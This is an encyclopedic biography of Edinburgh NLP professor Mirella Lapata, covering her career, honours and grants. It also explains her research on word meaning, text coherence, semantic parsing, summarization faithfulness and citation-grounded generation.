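# Mirella Lapata: career, research and public views on AI

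## Education, academic posts, honours and present role

Mirella Lapata is a computer scientist and professor of natural language processing at the University of Edinburgh, where she has taught since 2005. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to analyse, understand and produce human language. Much of the field now works with language models, which are programs trained to predict the next words of a text from the words so far. Very large ones power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lapata finished her thesis in 2000, long before such systems existed, so her career spans the field's move from counting words in text collections to training neural networks. On her University of Edinburgh homepage, she says she now aims to build AI systems that can reason, cope with unfamiliar situations and back their answers with evidence people can verify.

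### Education and posts

Lapata took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University before her doctorate at Edinburgh. Her first degree is harder to trace, and Academia Europaea's *Mirella Lapata*, a dated list of her posts and honours that starts in 2001, does not include it.

Lapata's doctoral supervisors were Alex Lascarides, Chris Brew and Steve Finch. She thanks Lascarides for "penetrating criticism" and Brew for a "keen eye for mathematical detail" in the acknowledgements of her thesis, *The Acquisition and Modeling of Lexical Knowledge* (2000). The thesis, which she signed as Maria Lapata, is about using statistics from large bodies of text to find the most likely meaning of ambiguous word combinations. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and two Greek foundations, the Lilian Voudouri and the Alexander S. Onassis, funded the work.

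Sources give different years for Lapata's doctorate. The title page of her thesis is dated 2000, but the University of Edinburgh dates the degree to 1998–2001 in its research profile of her, and the library catalogue WorldCat lists the thesis under 2001. She probably finished the thesis in 2000 and received the degree the following year, which would account for all three dates. For the thesis itself, 2000 is the right year.

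Lapata was a research fellow in computational linguistics at Saarland University in Germany in 2001, went to AT&T Labs Research in 2002, and became a lecturer in computer science at the University of Sheffield in 2003. She returned to the University of Edinburgh in 2005 as a lecturer in the School of Informatics. The university made her a reader, the British grade just below professor, in 2007 and a professor in 2012. She was also a visiting professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI laboratory in 2013 and at the University of Washington in 2017.

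Alongside these posts, she has done much unpaid work for her field. Academia Europaea's curriculum vitae lists her as a conference chair for EMNLP in 2008, CoNLL in 2010, and EACL in 2012 and 2017, all established NLP conferences. She was also president of SIGDAT, which her speaker biography on the conference platform Underline describes as the group that organises EMNLP. Academia Europaea dates the presidency to 2016–2018, while Underline and the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Mirella Lapata* give only 2018. She has been an associate editor of several journals, including the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* from 2010 to 2017, and sat on a Royal Society working group on machine learning.

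### Honours and what they paid for

Some of Lapata's honours are research grants that selection panels award to a named person, and others are prizes or elections that bring little or no money. The grants matter more for understanding how her group grew.

Lapata received her first large award when she moved back to Edinburgh. It was an Advanced Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder for computer science, which gave these fellowships to individual researchers at a fairly early stage. The fellowship ran from February 2005 to January 2010 and funded a project on "text-to-text generation", meaning programs that take in one text and write another, such as a shorter version of it. She also won best paper awards at the EMNLP conference in 2002 and 2007.

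Lapata then became the first recipient of the Karen Spärck Jones Award. It commemorates a Cambridge computer scientist who introduced inverse document frequency, a way of ranking search results that gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. BCS, the professional body once known as the British Computer Society, presents the award with its specialist group on information retrieval, the science behind search engines. According to BCS's *Karen Spärck Jones Award*, it recognises researchers who have advanced NLP or information retrieval through significant experimental work. The first call for nominations, which Kruschwitz (2009) circulated as *BCS/ BCS IRSG Karen Sparck Jones Award*, restricted it to people with no more than ten years' experience after the doctorate. The winner would receive a certificate, a trophy, 1,000 in cash and travel to the European Conference on Information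 Retrieval to give a keynote.

That call also explains why the award appears under two years. The organisers planned to notify the winner on 15 December 2009 and hold the keynote at the conference of 28–31 March 2010. Academia Europaea dates the award to 2010, but BCS's official list of winners puts Lapata under 2009 and Evgeniy Gabrilovich, then at Yahoo, under 2010, so 2009 is correct. Lapata later served on BCS's panel for the same award.

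A separate Karen Spärck Jones Lecture honours women in computing research. It has a different organiser, the BCS Academy of Computing, and in 2019 it had a different sponsor, IBM. The two are easy to confuse, because BCS chose Lapata for this one too. She was to give the lecture at Imperial College London on 23 October 2019. *Karen Spärk Jones Lecture and Award* (2019), a note from BCS's own information retrieval group (IRSG) meant to clear the matter up, says that its writer had been "very confused" and that the two have only the name in common.

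Her largest personal grant with a published figure was a €1.9 million Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. These grants go to researchers who already have a record of independent work and want to build up a team. Lapata's paid for TransModal, a project on turning other kinds of data, such as images, into text. According to *Translating from Multiple Modalities into Text*, the European Commission's CORDIS record of the project, it aimed to make electronic data more accessible to people and computers by building new kinds of translation model. These would use neural networks to learn general representations of each kind of data, then express them in ordinary language. Academia Europaea lists the grant under both 2015 and 2016, most likely because the ERC chose the project in one year and the work began in the next. Lapata's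 homepage dates the project from September 2016 to August 2021, but the last reporting period in the Commission's record ends in August 2022.

Academia Europaea also lists two dates, 2017 and 2018, for Lapata's Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award, worth £150,000. The scheme helped British universities top up the salaries of scientists they wanted to attract or keep. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, has since given her a Turing AI fellowship, which runs from 2021 to 2027.

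In 2019 Lapata became a fellow of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, and of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for NLP. She was one of six ACL fellows chosen that year, and the society praised her methods for extracting and representing knowledge and her "strong contributions to natural language generation" (University of Edinburgh, 2024). Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy, elected her to its informatics section in 2020.

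In September 2025 Lapata won the BCS Lovelace Medal for Computing Research, which the University of Edinburgh calls one of the highest honours in British computing. Earlier winners include Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Karen Spärck Jones. A panel picks the winner based on the originality, impact and ethical implications of the work.

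In its citation, BCS (2025) credited Lapata with changing how machines understand and write "human-like narratives from text and structured data", and with connecting language to images and video. It also said these advances had shaped technologies in everyday use, but this is hard to check because it didn't name any. The rest of the citation fairly describes her published work. Lapata responded that computing research is most exciting when theory meets practical use.

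### The post at Edinburgh

Lapata's formal title is Personal Chair in Natural Language Processing. A personal chair is a professorship that a university creates for a particular scholar, and it usually lapses when that person leaves. The University of Edinburgh's *Prof Mirella Lapata* lists her in the Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation, the part of the School of Informatics that covers language, speech, cognition and machine learning. She also belongs to EdinburghNLP, the university's natural language processing group, which she describes as one of the largest in the world.

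Two newer Edinburgh centres overlap with her work. The Generative AI Laboratory studies generative AI, which produces text or images, and its place in society. It draws on researchers from across the university and profiles Lapata on its website. The Edinburgh Laboratory for Integrated Artificial Intelligence, in the School of Informatics, has the narrower technical aim of improving neural networks' ability to reason.

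She also lists among her current projects two doctoral training centres, in which a public funder pays for whole year-groups of PhD students who train together. The older one, in natural language processing, runs from 2019 to 2027 with £6.8 million from EPSRC. Its successor, in "designing responsible" NLP, runs from 2024 to 2032 and is based in the university's Edinburgh Futures Institute, where researchers from many disciplines work on social problems. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Responsible Natural Language Processing* announced a first cohort of 10 to 12 students for September 2024, with four more cohorts to follow. If those are of similar size, the centre will train between 50 and 60 people.

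Companies have also funded part of her research. Amazon gave her a faculty award of £120,000 in 2017 and later funded two projects, one on turning questions into formal queries and one on summarizing films and other creative work. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, funded work on question answering from 2021 to 2024. IARPA, the agency that sponsors research for the US intelligence services, provided $500,000 for a project on finding information in foreign languages. Going by the published sums, her research has received far more money from public funders than from companies.

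### The SOFAIR Lab

The newest project on Lapata's list is the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which UKRI announced in June 2026. David Barber of University College London (UCL) leads it, and the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Oxford are partners.

SOFAIR's starting point is that nearly all current AI relies on a few architectures, which need huge amounts of data and computing power. Its researchers will look for other architectures, including ones that run on hardware most people and institutions can get, and release the results as open-source software. Barber argues for this work on both scientific and political grounds, saying that today's systems still make basic errors, such as answering questions wrongly, and that Britain should depend less on a handful of foreign suppliers.

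The University of Oxford, one of the partners, says in *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* that the lab wants to address weaknesses in robust reasoning, awareness of uncertainty and explainability. It adds that SOFAIR is developing its own open-source "frontier" model that handles several kinds of data, as a testbed for new ideas. PhD students will be based at UCL and make long visits to the partner universities.

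The lab grew out of the AI Hub in Generative Models, a consortium that began in 2024 and to which Lapata also belongs. In Niven's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*, Barber says that experience from the Hub greatly strengthened the bid and that many Hub members have joined the lab.

SOFAIR's share of the funding is not yet settled. UKRI first planned to give a single lab up to £40 million, but then chose two, SOFAIR and an Oxford-led lab called BOLD, to share up to £60 million. An even split would give each up to £30 million, a quarter less than first planned for one lab. According to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper more reliable*, the money will be spread over six years, and the labs will also get access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds.

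Only a first instalment of about £8 million per lab is certain. That figure fits the original call, UKRI's *Funding opportunity*, under which EPSRC would pay up to £6 million for research (80% of an 18-month grant costed at up to £7.5 million) and up to £1.9 million to train at least ten doctoral students. The rest of the funding depends on a review that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. Under the call, the lab submits a full proposal about six months after it starts, an expert panel interviews the team, and a five-year grant can then begin on 1 May 2027. EPSRC aimed to confirm the result by the start of February 2027. As of early December 2026, no outcome had been made public, and the later years of SOFAIR remained unfunded.

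### Students and collaborators

In November 2026 Lapata's homepage listed eight current and 33 former doctoral students, plus four postdoctoral researchers. The first of the former students, Sebastian Padó, finished in 2007. Sixteen of the 33 have finished since 2020, about twice as many per year as before.

Their theses roughly reflect how the field has changed. James Clarke (2008) shortened sentences with integer linear programming, a classical optimization technique. Li Dong (2019) used neural networks to let people query computers in plain language. Yao Fu's thesis (2024) is about complex reasoning in large language models, and Agostina Calabrese's (2026) is about detecting hate speech in a way that human moderators can follow.

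Several former students went on to academic posts: Padó at the University of Stuttgart, Yansong Feng at Peking University, Siva Reddy at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, and Lea Frermann at the University of Melbourne. Dong joined Microsoft Research. His work with Lapata had earned an honourable mention for best paper at the ACL's 2018 conference.

Lapata still works with people she knew as a doctoral student. In her thesis she thanked Frank Keller, then a fellow researcher at Edinburgh, for reading chapters several times and being "always keen to point out flaws". More than 25 years later, they co-supervise a doctoral student and still publish together, mostly on stories and film. Alex Lascarides, who supervised Lapata's doctorate, co-wrote one of their 2026 papers, on audio description for movies. Jeff Pan, another regular collaborator, co-supervises one of Lapata's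 current students and has held grants with her since 2021.

Since 2024, Lapata's most frequent co-author has been Fantine Huot, a researcher at Google, who co-wrote nine of the papers on Lapata's homepage. Jonathan Berant and Shashi Narayan, who have also done research at Google, have co-written several more of her recent papers, as has her former student Reinald Kim Amplayo. Neither Lapata's homepage nor Academia Europaea's record of her career lists a Google post for her.

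## Research on word meaning, coherence and semantic parsing

Between 2000 and 2018 Lapata worked on meaning at several scales, from pairs of words to whole texts.

### Readings for ambiguous phrases

The meaning of "fast" depends on the noun it modifies. A fast plane is one that flies fast, while a fast book is one that somebody can read fast. "Slow" changes meaning in the same way. Linguists call this systematic polysemy, because the same shift occurs across a whole class of words, unlike the accidental ambiguity of "date", which can mean a fruit or an appointment.

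Around 2000, theories of word meaning could generate the possible readings of such phrases but rarely ranked them. A fast plane, as Lapata points out in her thesis, could also be one that takes off or arrives fast, and "student criticism" could mean criticism by students or of them. Preferences can vary even within a class of words. "Oak" and "mahogany" can each mean a tree or its wood, but "oak" suggests the tree first and "mahogany" the wood. Nobody could write down such preferences by hand for every word.

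Lapata used large text collections such as the British National Corpus to estimate the most likely meanings of phrases. She used software that picks out phrases and simple grammatical relations without analysing each sentence in full, then counted which words occurred together. For "fast plane", the method counts how often planes fly, land or arrive, and how often each of those verbs goes with "fast". A verb that scores well on both counts gives the preferred meaning. For "student criticism", the program can compare how often students criticise with how often somebody criticises them.

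Her Bayesian model combines this evidence with a prior probability, an estimate of how common each meaning is overall. For verbs, she took the priors from Beth Levin's 1993 classification of English verbs by meaning and grammar. Many noun compounds are too rare to count directly, so she used smoothing, which estimates missing frequencies from those the collection does contain. She tested the adjective readings against human judgements and a cruder baseline, and concluded that one simple model was general enough for verbs, adjective–noun pairs and noun compounds.

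The ranking is the same in every context, though, so the top-ranked meaning of "slow book" is a book that reads slowly, even in a passage about a publisher's delays. Lapata accepted this because she wanted a default that another program could override. Large language models have made the separate default unnecessary, since they compute a new representation of each word from the text around it. They still learn word senses from usage, as her model did, rather than from a hand-written list.

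### The entity grid

A program that writes or summarizes text also has to put its sentences in a sensible order. In *Modeling Local Coherence* (2005), Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lapata proposed the entity grid, a way to score this order. Their 2008 article of the same title gives the full method, with results on a cleaned-up version of the original data.

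They started from Centering Theory, a linguistic account in which coherent texts keep returning to the same people and things, often in prominent positions such as the subject. Earlier attempts to apply the theory relied on hand-annotated texts, whereas the entity grid needs only raw text and standard parsing software.

An example text might read, "The museum bought a painting at an auction. The painting needed repairs. The museum hired a restorer." The grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. S marks a subject, O an object, X any other role, and a dash means the sentence doesn't mention the entity.

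| Sentence | museum | painting | auction | repairs | restorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – | – |
| 2 | – | S | – | O | – |
| 3 | S | – | – | – | O |

Each step down a column is a transition. The painting is an object in the first sentence, a subject in the second and absent from the third, so its column contains [O S] and [S –]. The five columns have two transitions each, and two of these ten are [S –], so that transition has a probability of 0.2, while [O S] has 0.1. Four symbols allow 16 possible transitions between neighbouring sentences, and their probabilities form the text's feature vector, the list of numbers that a learning program works with.

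If the sentences are in reverse order, the reader encounters "the painting" before learning that anyone bought it. The words are the same, but [O S] falls to zero, [S O] rises from zero to 0.1, and [S –] drops to 0.1.

Barzilay and Lapata used a support vector machine, a standard learning method, to learn which transitions are good instead of deciding this by hand. It looks for feature weights **w** that give an original text a higher score than a shuffled copy of it: **w** · Φ(original) > **w** · Φ(shuffled), where Φ is the feature vector.

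For training, they took 100 newspaper articles about earthquakes and 100 reports of aviation accidents, and randomly reordered each one up to 20 times. They then tested the program on about 2,000 new pairs from each collection, where it had to tell the original from a reordered version. The full model was right for 87.2% of the earthquake pairs and 90.4% of the accident pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

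A rival method that compared the vocabulary of neighbouring sentences reached 81.0% on the earthquake stories and 87.3% on the accident reports. Another, which learned the usual order of topics in each kind of article, did about as well as the grid on the earthquake stories (88.0%) but much worse on the accident reports (75.8%), whose structure varies more.

The grid depends on identifying which phrases refer to the same thing, such as "Microsoft" and "the company", and the software for this does little better than chance on shuffled text. Barzilay and Lapata therefore ran it on the original text before shuffling, which helped the grid in this test, and they concede that this has "an oracle feel". When they matched only identical nouns instead, accuracy on the earthquake stories fell to 83.0%. The model also learned patterns specific to a genre along with coherence. After training on one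 collection and testing on the other, it scored only 67.0% on accidents and 69.7% on earthquakes.

The grid became a standard baseline, and Feng and Hirst (2012) developed a coherence model that beat it. Large language models now usually write well-ordered text without a separate coherence score, so the grid is no longer needed for its original purpose in text generation. Researchers can still use it to see exactly which entities raised or lowered a score.

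### Adding and multiplying word vectors

In the 2000s, many researchers represented a word as a vector, a list of numbers recording how often it occurs near other words. Words with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings, but it was unclear how best to make a vector for a phrase. Mitchell and Lapata (2008) compared several ways of doing this in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*. Jeff Mitchell was Lapata's doctoral student and wrote his 2011 thesis on the subject.

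Their worked example combines "horse" and "run", using invented counts for five context words:

| | animal | stable | village | gallop | jockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| run | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

Addition keeps everything that either word contributes, while multiplication keeps only the contexts they share. The entry for "jockey", which occurs near "horse" but not near "run", therefore becomes zero under multiplication. Mitchell and Lapata preferred multiplication on linguistic grounds, because each word then selects what is relevant in the other. Their real vectors had 2,000 entries, computed from words within five places of the target in the British National Corpus.

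In 2008 Mitchell and Lapata tested the methods on verbs whose sense depends on the subject. For instance, "glowed" is close in meaning to "burned" when the subject is a fire, but to "beamed" when it is a face. Forty-nine volunteers rated how similar such sentences were. *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (2010) extended the test to pairs of short phrases, such as "vast amount" and "large quantity", which 204 people rated. The table gives the correlation between each method's similarity scores and the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The last row shows how well one person's ratings matched everyone else's.

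| Method | Subject–verb (2008) | Adjective–noun (2010) | Noun–noun (2010) | Verb–object (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | .04 | .36 | .39 | .30 |
| Multiplication | .17 | .46 | .49 | .37 |
| Weighted addition | .09 | .44 | .41 | .34 |
| Dilation | – | .44 | .41 | .38 |
| Human agreement | .40 | .52 | .49 | .55 |

Multiplication beat simple addition in every comparison, and for noun–noun phrases it matched human agreement. In the 2008 study, however, even the best method, a mixture of addition and multiplication, scored only .19, less than half the figure for human agreement.

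The advantage also depended on the kind of vector. Mitchell and Lapata repeated the 2010 test with vectors from a topic model, which record how strongly a word is associated with each of 100 themes. Addition scored .37, .45 and .40 on the three phrase types, while multiplication scored .25, .45 and .34. Most entries in these vectors are close to zero, so multiplying them destroys much of the information.

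An obvious objection is that neither operation takes any account of word order. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same vector. Mitchell and Lapata raised this themselves and called insensitivity to syntax "a significant weakness". Part of their answer was to include two methods that treat the words unequally. Weighted addition multiplies each vector by its own constant before adding. Dilation stretches one vector, **v**, in the direction of the other, **u**:

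**p** = (**u** · **u**)**v** + (*k* − 1)(**u** · **v**)**u**

Here *k* sets the amount of stretching. They admitted that both methods capture syntax only to a limited extent. But they pointed out that plain multiplication did best on ordinary vectors even though it ignores word order, and that methods designed to bind words into a structure did no better. One of these, circular convolution, never scored above .17 with either kind of vector.

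That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the test always compared phrases of the same grammatical form, so no method had to distinguish a phrase from its reversal. In *Evaluating Distributional Models of Semantics for Syntactically Invariant Inference*, Cheung and Penn (2012) made a related complaint about the field, that its models usually covered very few syntactic contexts and its tests reflected this. They proposed judging phrase representations by the inferences those representations support.

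Large language models have largely replaced these methods. The models take the position of each word into account and compute its vector from the whole passage, so they can distinguish the two sentences about John and Mary. Many search systems still add and average word vectors to get one vector for a passage, but those word vectors now reflect order and context.

### From questions to database queries

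Lapata's work with Li Dong, another of her doctoral students, was on semantic parsing: translating a sentence into a formal expression, such as a database query, that a computer can execute. Her ERC grant helped pay for it. One of their examples is the request "all flights from dallas before 10am", which becomes, in slightly simplified notation:

`(lambda $0 (and (flight $0) (from $0 dallas) (< (departure_time $0) 1000)))`

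The symbol `$0` stands for the thing to find, which must be a flight that leaves Dallas before 10:00.

Earlier semantic parsers mostly relied on hand-built templates, specialised dictionaries and features that suited one database or query language. Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, instead trained a general neural network on pairs of questions and queries. An encoder reads the question word by word and turns it into vectors. A decoder then writes the query one symbol at a time, using attention to give more weight to the question words most relevant to the next symbol. The better of their two versions writes the outer layer of the query first and then fills in each bracketed part, which suits the nested structure of queries.

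They scored a query as correct only if it matched the reference query. The version with attention got 90.0% right on Jobs, a set of questions about job listings, 87.1% on Geo, about US geography, and 84.6% on ATIS, about flights. Without attention, the scores fell to 83.6%, 76.8% and 77.5%. A few earlier systems scored slightly higher, up to 90.7% on Jobs and 89.0% on Geo, though those two scores were based on correct answers rather than matching queries. The advance was a single design that worked across subjects and query languages without hand-made features.

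Dong and Lapata still had to prepare the data by replacing names and numbers with placeholders, which they restored afterwards. About 92% of the city names in Geo appeared fewer than four times in the training data, too rarely for the network to learn them.

Their second model splits the decoder's work in two. Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Coarse-to-Fine Decoding for Neural Semantic Parsing*, first generate a sketch of the query without its details. For the Dallas request the sketch, simplified in the same way, is:

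`(lambda (and flight@1 from@2 (< departure_time@1 ?)))`

The number after `@` shows how many arguments are missing, so `from@2` still needs a flight and a city. A second decoder takes the question and the sketch and fills in the rest. If *x* is the question, *a* the sketch and *y* the query, the model computes *p*(*y*|*x*) as *p*(*a*|*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*). Different questions often share a sketch, so the model can learn from all of them together. Her group later applied a similar idea to prose by planning a text's content before writing it.

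Dong and Lapata compared this with an otherwise similar model that wrote the query in one go. They added two larger tests. In Django, the model writes lines of Python code, and in WikiSQL, it writes queries to tables from Wikipedia.

| Test | One stage | Sketch, then details | With the correct sketch supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geo | 85.0% | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| ATIS | 85.3% | 87.7% | 95.1% |
| Django | 69.5% | 74.1% | 83.0% |
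| WikiSQL | 68.8% | 71.7% | 73.0% |

The last column shows where the remaining errors came from. On Geo and ATIS, a perfect sketch would have removed about half of them or more. On WikiSQL it would have helped little, because the model already got 95.9% of the sketches right and made most of its errors in the details. It answered 78.5% of the WikiSQL questions correctly, counting queries that differed from the reference but still returned the right answer.

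In WikiSQL, the correct query for a question also depends on the table. "How many presidents graduated from A?" requires counting rows if the table lists presidents by name, but reading a number if it has a column called "Number of Presidents". Dong and Lapata therefore had the encoder read the column names along with the question. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, slightly more than removing the sketch did.

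General-purpose language models, most of which are built around attention, can now write database queries on request, without a separate parser for each database. Users still commonly give them the table's column names. The task is still an active research topic, partly because requests can be ambiguous. Dong and Lapata noted in 2016 that "6 o'clock" can mean morning or evening. Lapata's University of Edinburgh homepage lists several recent papers on this problem with her former student Irina Saparina, including *AMBROSIA* (2024), a benchmark for turning ambiguous questions into database queries, and *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), on generating the possible interpretations before parsing.

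## Research on faithful summarization and machine reasoning

From about 2018, much of Lapata's research dealt with neural networks that write whole summaries, reports and stories. Their output was fluent but often contained factual errors, which she tried to measure or reduce in several projects.

### One-sentence news summaries

The simplest way to summarize an article is to copy its most important sentences. Abstractive summarization instead means writing a summary in new words. In 2018, the big news collections that researchers used for training still favoured copying. A program could do very well on stories from CNN and the Daily Mail by repeating the first three or four sentences.

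*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, short for "extreme summarization", a dataset on which copying sentences from the article fails as a way to summarize it. It contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, collected from a web archive. BBC articles often open with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author and labeled in the page's code. A program could therefore extract that sentence as the summary and keep the rest, 431 words on average, as the text to summarize.

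About 36% of the words in these summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for CNN. For two-word sequences, the figures are 83% and 54%. Even a program that used the real summary to pick the closest-matching sentence in the article scored only 8.8 on ROUGE-2, a measure of shared two-word sequences. The equivalent program for CNN scored 28.6.

The team's own system combined a neural network with information about the article's topics. To test it, they wrote 100 questions based on the BBC's summaries of 50 articles, then asked people to answer them using only a summary. People got 46% right with the new system's summaries, 31% with those of a similar network that lacked the topic information, and 97% with the BBC's own.

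### How often the systems hallucinated

A generated text is faithful if its source supports everything in it. Hallucination is content that the source or the facts do not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues measured how common hallucination was on XSum in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). Narayan had moved to Google by then, and Lapata was not an author.

They took 500 articles and five summaries of each, one by the BBC and four by different systems, including the 2018 topic-based one. Three trained annotators read each summary against its article and marked any unsupported words. They labelled an error intrinsic if it misrepresented something in the article, as when a system called the mayoral candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They labelled it extrinsic if it added something that wasn't in the article, such as the name "Nigel Goldsmith"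 in a summary about Zac Goldsmith. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word.

| Source of the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that can copy words | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 |
| Topic-based network (2018) | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 |
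| Transformer pretrained on other text | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 |
| BBC journalists | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 |

Both the data and the models contributed to the hallucinations. The BBC's sentences are introductions, so they often contain a detail that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The one about Goldsmith gives the year of the election, 2016, which appears nowhere else in the article. These extra details made XSum hard to solve by copying, but they also encouraged hallucination, because a model trained on thousands of such examples learns to add details without a journalist's knowledge of the story.

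The data can't explain all of the systems' errors, though. All four systems garbled the article's own information more than twice as often as the journalists did. The systems' additions were also usually false. In a second round, annotators checked the systems' unfaithful summaries using Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the pretrained model's hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues assumed the BBC's additions were true and did not check them.

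They also argued that a summary may include background knowledge if it is true and improves the summary. That is reasonable for a journalist, but a reader who has only the article can't tell a true addition from an invented one.

ROUGE scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at only 0.20 or less, so they were little help in finding the errors. An entailment classifier, a program that estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43. Using it to choose among the four systems' summaries produced faithful ones 31.5% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. All these rates come from small models from before 2020, so they don't indicate how often current chatbots hallucinate.

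### Planning before writing

Lapata's group had already been working on one possible remedy, the content plan. The system first produces an explicit outline of what the text will say and in what order, then writes the text. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) tried this on reports of professional basketball games. Each game came with a table of about 628 records, such as "Isaiah Thomas, points, 23", and a journalist's report of about 337 words.

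The system first turns each record into a vector and compares it with the others, since a player's high score makes related statistics more worth reporting. A planner then picks records one at a time, in the order the report should mention them. For one game the plan starts with the Boston Celtics and their 105 points, then the Indiana Pacers and their 99. Finally, a second network turns the plan into prose and can copy names and numbers straight from it. If *r* is the table, *z* the plan and *y* the report, the probability of a report is

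*p*(*y*|*r*) = Σ *p*(*z*|*r*) × *p*(*y*|*r*, *z*)

where the sum runs over possible plans. In practice the system looks for the most likely plan and uses that one. This is close to the sketch-then-details method that Dong and Lapata used for database queries. No one had written plans for the training reports, so the team used another program to work out which records each report mentioned, and in what order.

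In the new system's reports on 728 test games, 87.5% of the facts that a checking program found matched the table, up from 74.8% for the best earlier neural system. Human readers found 0.90 contradictions per sentence in the new system's reports, compared with 1.09 in the earlier system's and 0.28 in the journalists'. Reports from a fill-in-the-blanks template had 0.21 but were stilted.

The new reports also included more of the facts that the journalists had chosen, 51.2% compared with 36.2%. When the researchers supplied the plan taken from the journalist's report, factual accuracy on their development games rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%, so better plans alone would have removed few of the remaining errors. One sample report correctly gives the Golden State Warriors' record as 10–2, then gives them the Celtics' 6–6 record later in the same sentence. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational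 Sequential Planning* (2022) describes a later system that plans and writes one paragraph at a time, basing each new plan on the text so far. This suits longer reports because the system doesn't have to fix the whole outline in advance.

### Adding citations

In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) combined plans with references to sources. The paper gives Lapata's affiliation as Google DeepMind.

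Their system receives a question and ten passages from the web. It first writes a plan made up of smaller questions, then an answer with a passage number after each sentence. In one version the model writes the smaller questions itself, while in the other it copies them from lists that a separate program has prepared for each passage. Copying ties the plan more closely to the sources.

The training answers came from Wikipedia and had no such citations. The researchers added them automatically, using an entailment classifier to find the passage that best supported each sentence. They used the same classifier to score the finished system, and also asked people to check the citations in 50 answers.

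| System | Supported, by classifier | Fully supported, by people | Unsupported, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, no plan | 72.6% | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Plan with new questions | 74.2% | 49.4% | 43.6% |
| Plan with copied questions | 74.4% | 58.3% | 36.9% |

Copying the questions improved results by more than 11 percentage points in the human check, but over a third of the cited sentences still had no support in the passages they cited. The classifier's scores were much higher, perhaps because the model was trained on citations selected by the same classifier.

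A citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim, because the model generates the citation the same way it generates the rest of the answer. It predicts the passage number like any other symbol, and nothing checks the passage before the number appears. With a citation, a reader can at least look up the source and find the error.

An answer can be supported by its citations and still be poor. On two unfamiliar sets of questions, people judged 88.1% of the cited sentences from the version with new questions fully supported, compared with 76.5% for a 2023 version of ChatGPT. But across the full benchmark of three question sets, that version scored 17.3 for correctness, against ChatGPT's 24.4. From February 2024 to February 2025, Lapata also had a grant from Innovate UK, a public funder of business innovation, for work on hallucination in language models.

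### True facts in a misleading order

Checking every statement separately can still miss a falsehood. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent. She left him and later went out with John. If a text puts the outing first, it suggests that Amy provoked the violence, even though each event really happened. ("Information alignment" here means agreement between a text and its source, not the alignment of AI systems with what people want.)

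The team built 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth new story in the shuffled order. The team tested how often automatic checkers scored the accurate version higher than the misleading one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

FactScore, a widely used method that splits a text into small facts and checks each one, scored 50.5%. The same language model did better, at 64.2%, when it simply judged the whole text at once. The team's own method, DoveScore, checks the facts and also compares the order of events with the source:

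DoveScore = *α* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *α*) × *D*

*E* is the share of events that are correct, *D* is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and *α* is the proportion of facts that are events. *O* is 1 if the events are in the right order and falls to 0 if they are fully reversed. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, but half of the event pairs are in the wrong order. A fact-by-fact check gives it a perfect score, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

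DoveScore reached 65.3%, far better than FactScore but only one point above the whole-text judge. On the most lightly shuffled stories, the best whole-text judge beat it. DoveScore's practical advantage is that it can show which facts are wrong and whether the order is wrong. The misleading stories were all machine-made. The judges were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

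### The Turing AI fellowship

Lapata's Turing AI fellowship, "Teaching Machines to Reason like Humans", came with £3.9 million to set up the Edinburgh Laboratory for Integrated Artificial Intelligence. Thirteen partners, including the BBC, the British Library and Google DeepMind, were to provide further funding. The University of Edinburgh said in *Mirella Lapata will teach machines to reason* (2021) that no AI system could yet read a book or watch a film and then answer questions about it that a child could answer. Language models can now do much of this.

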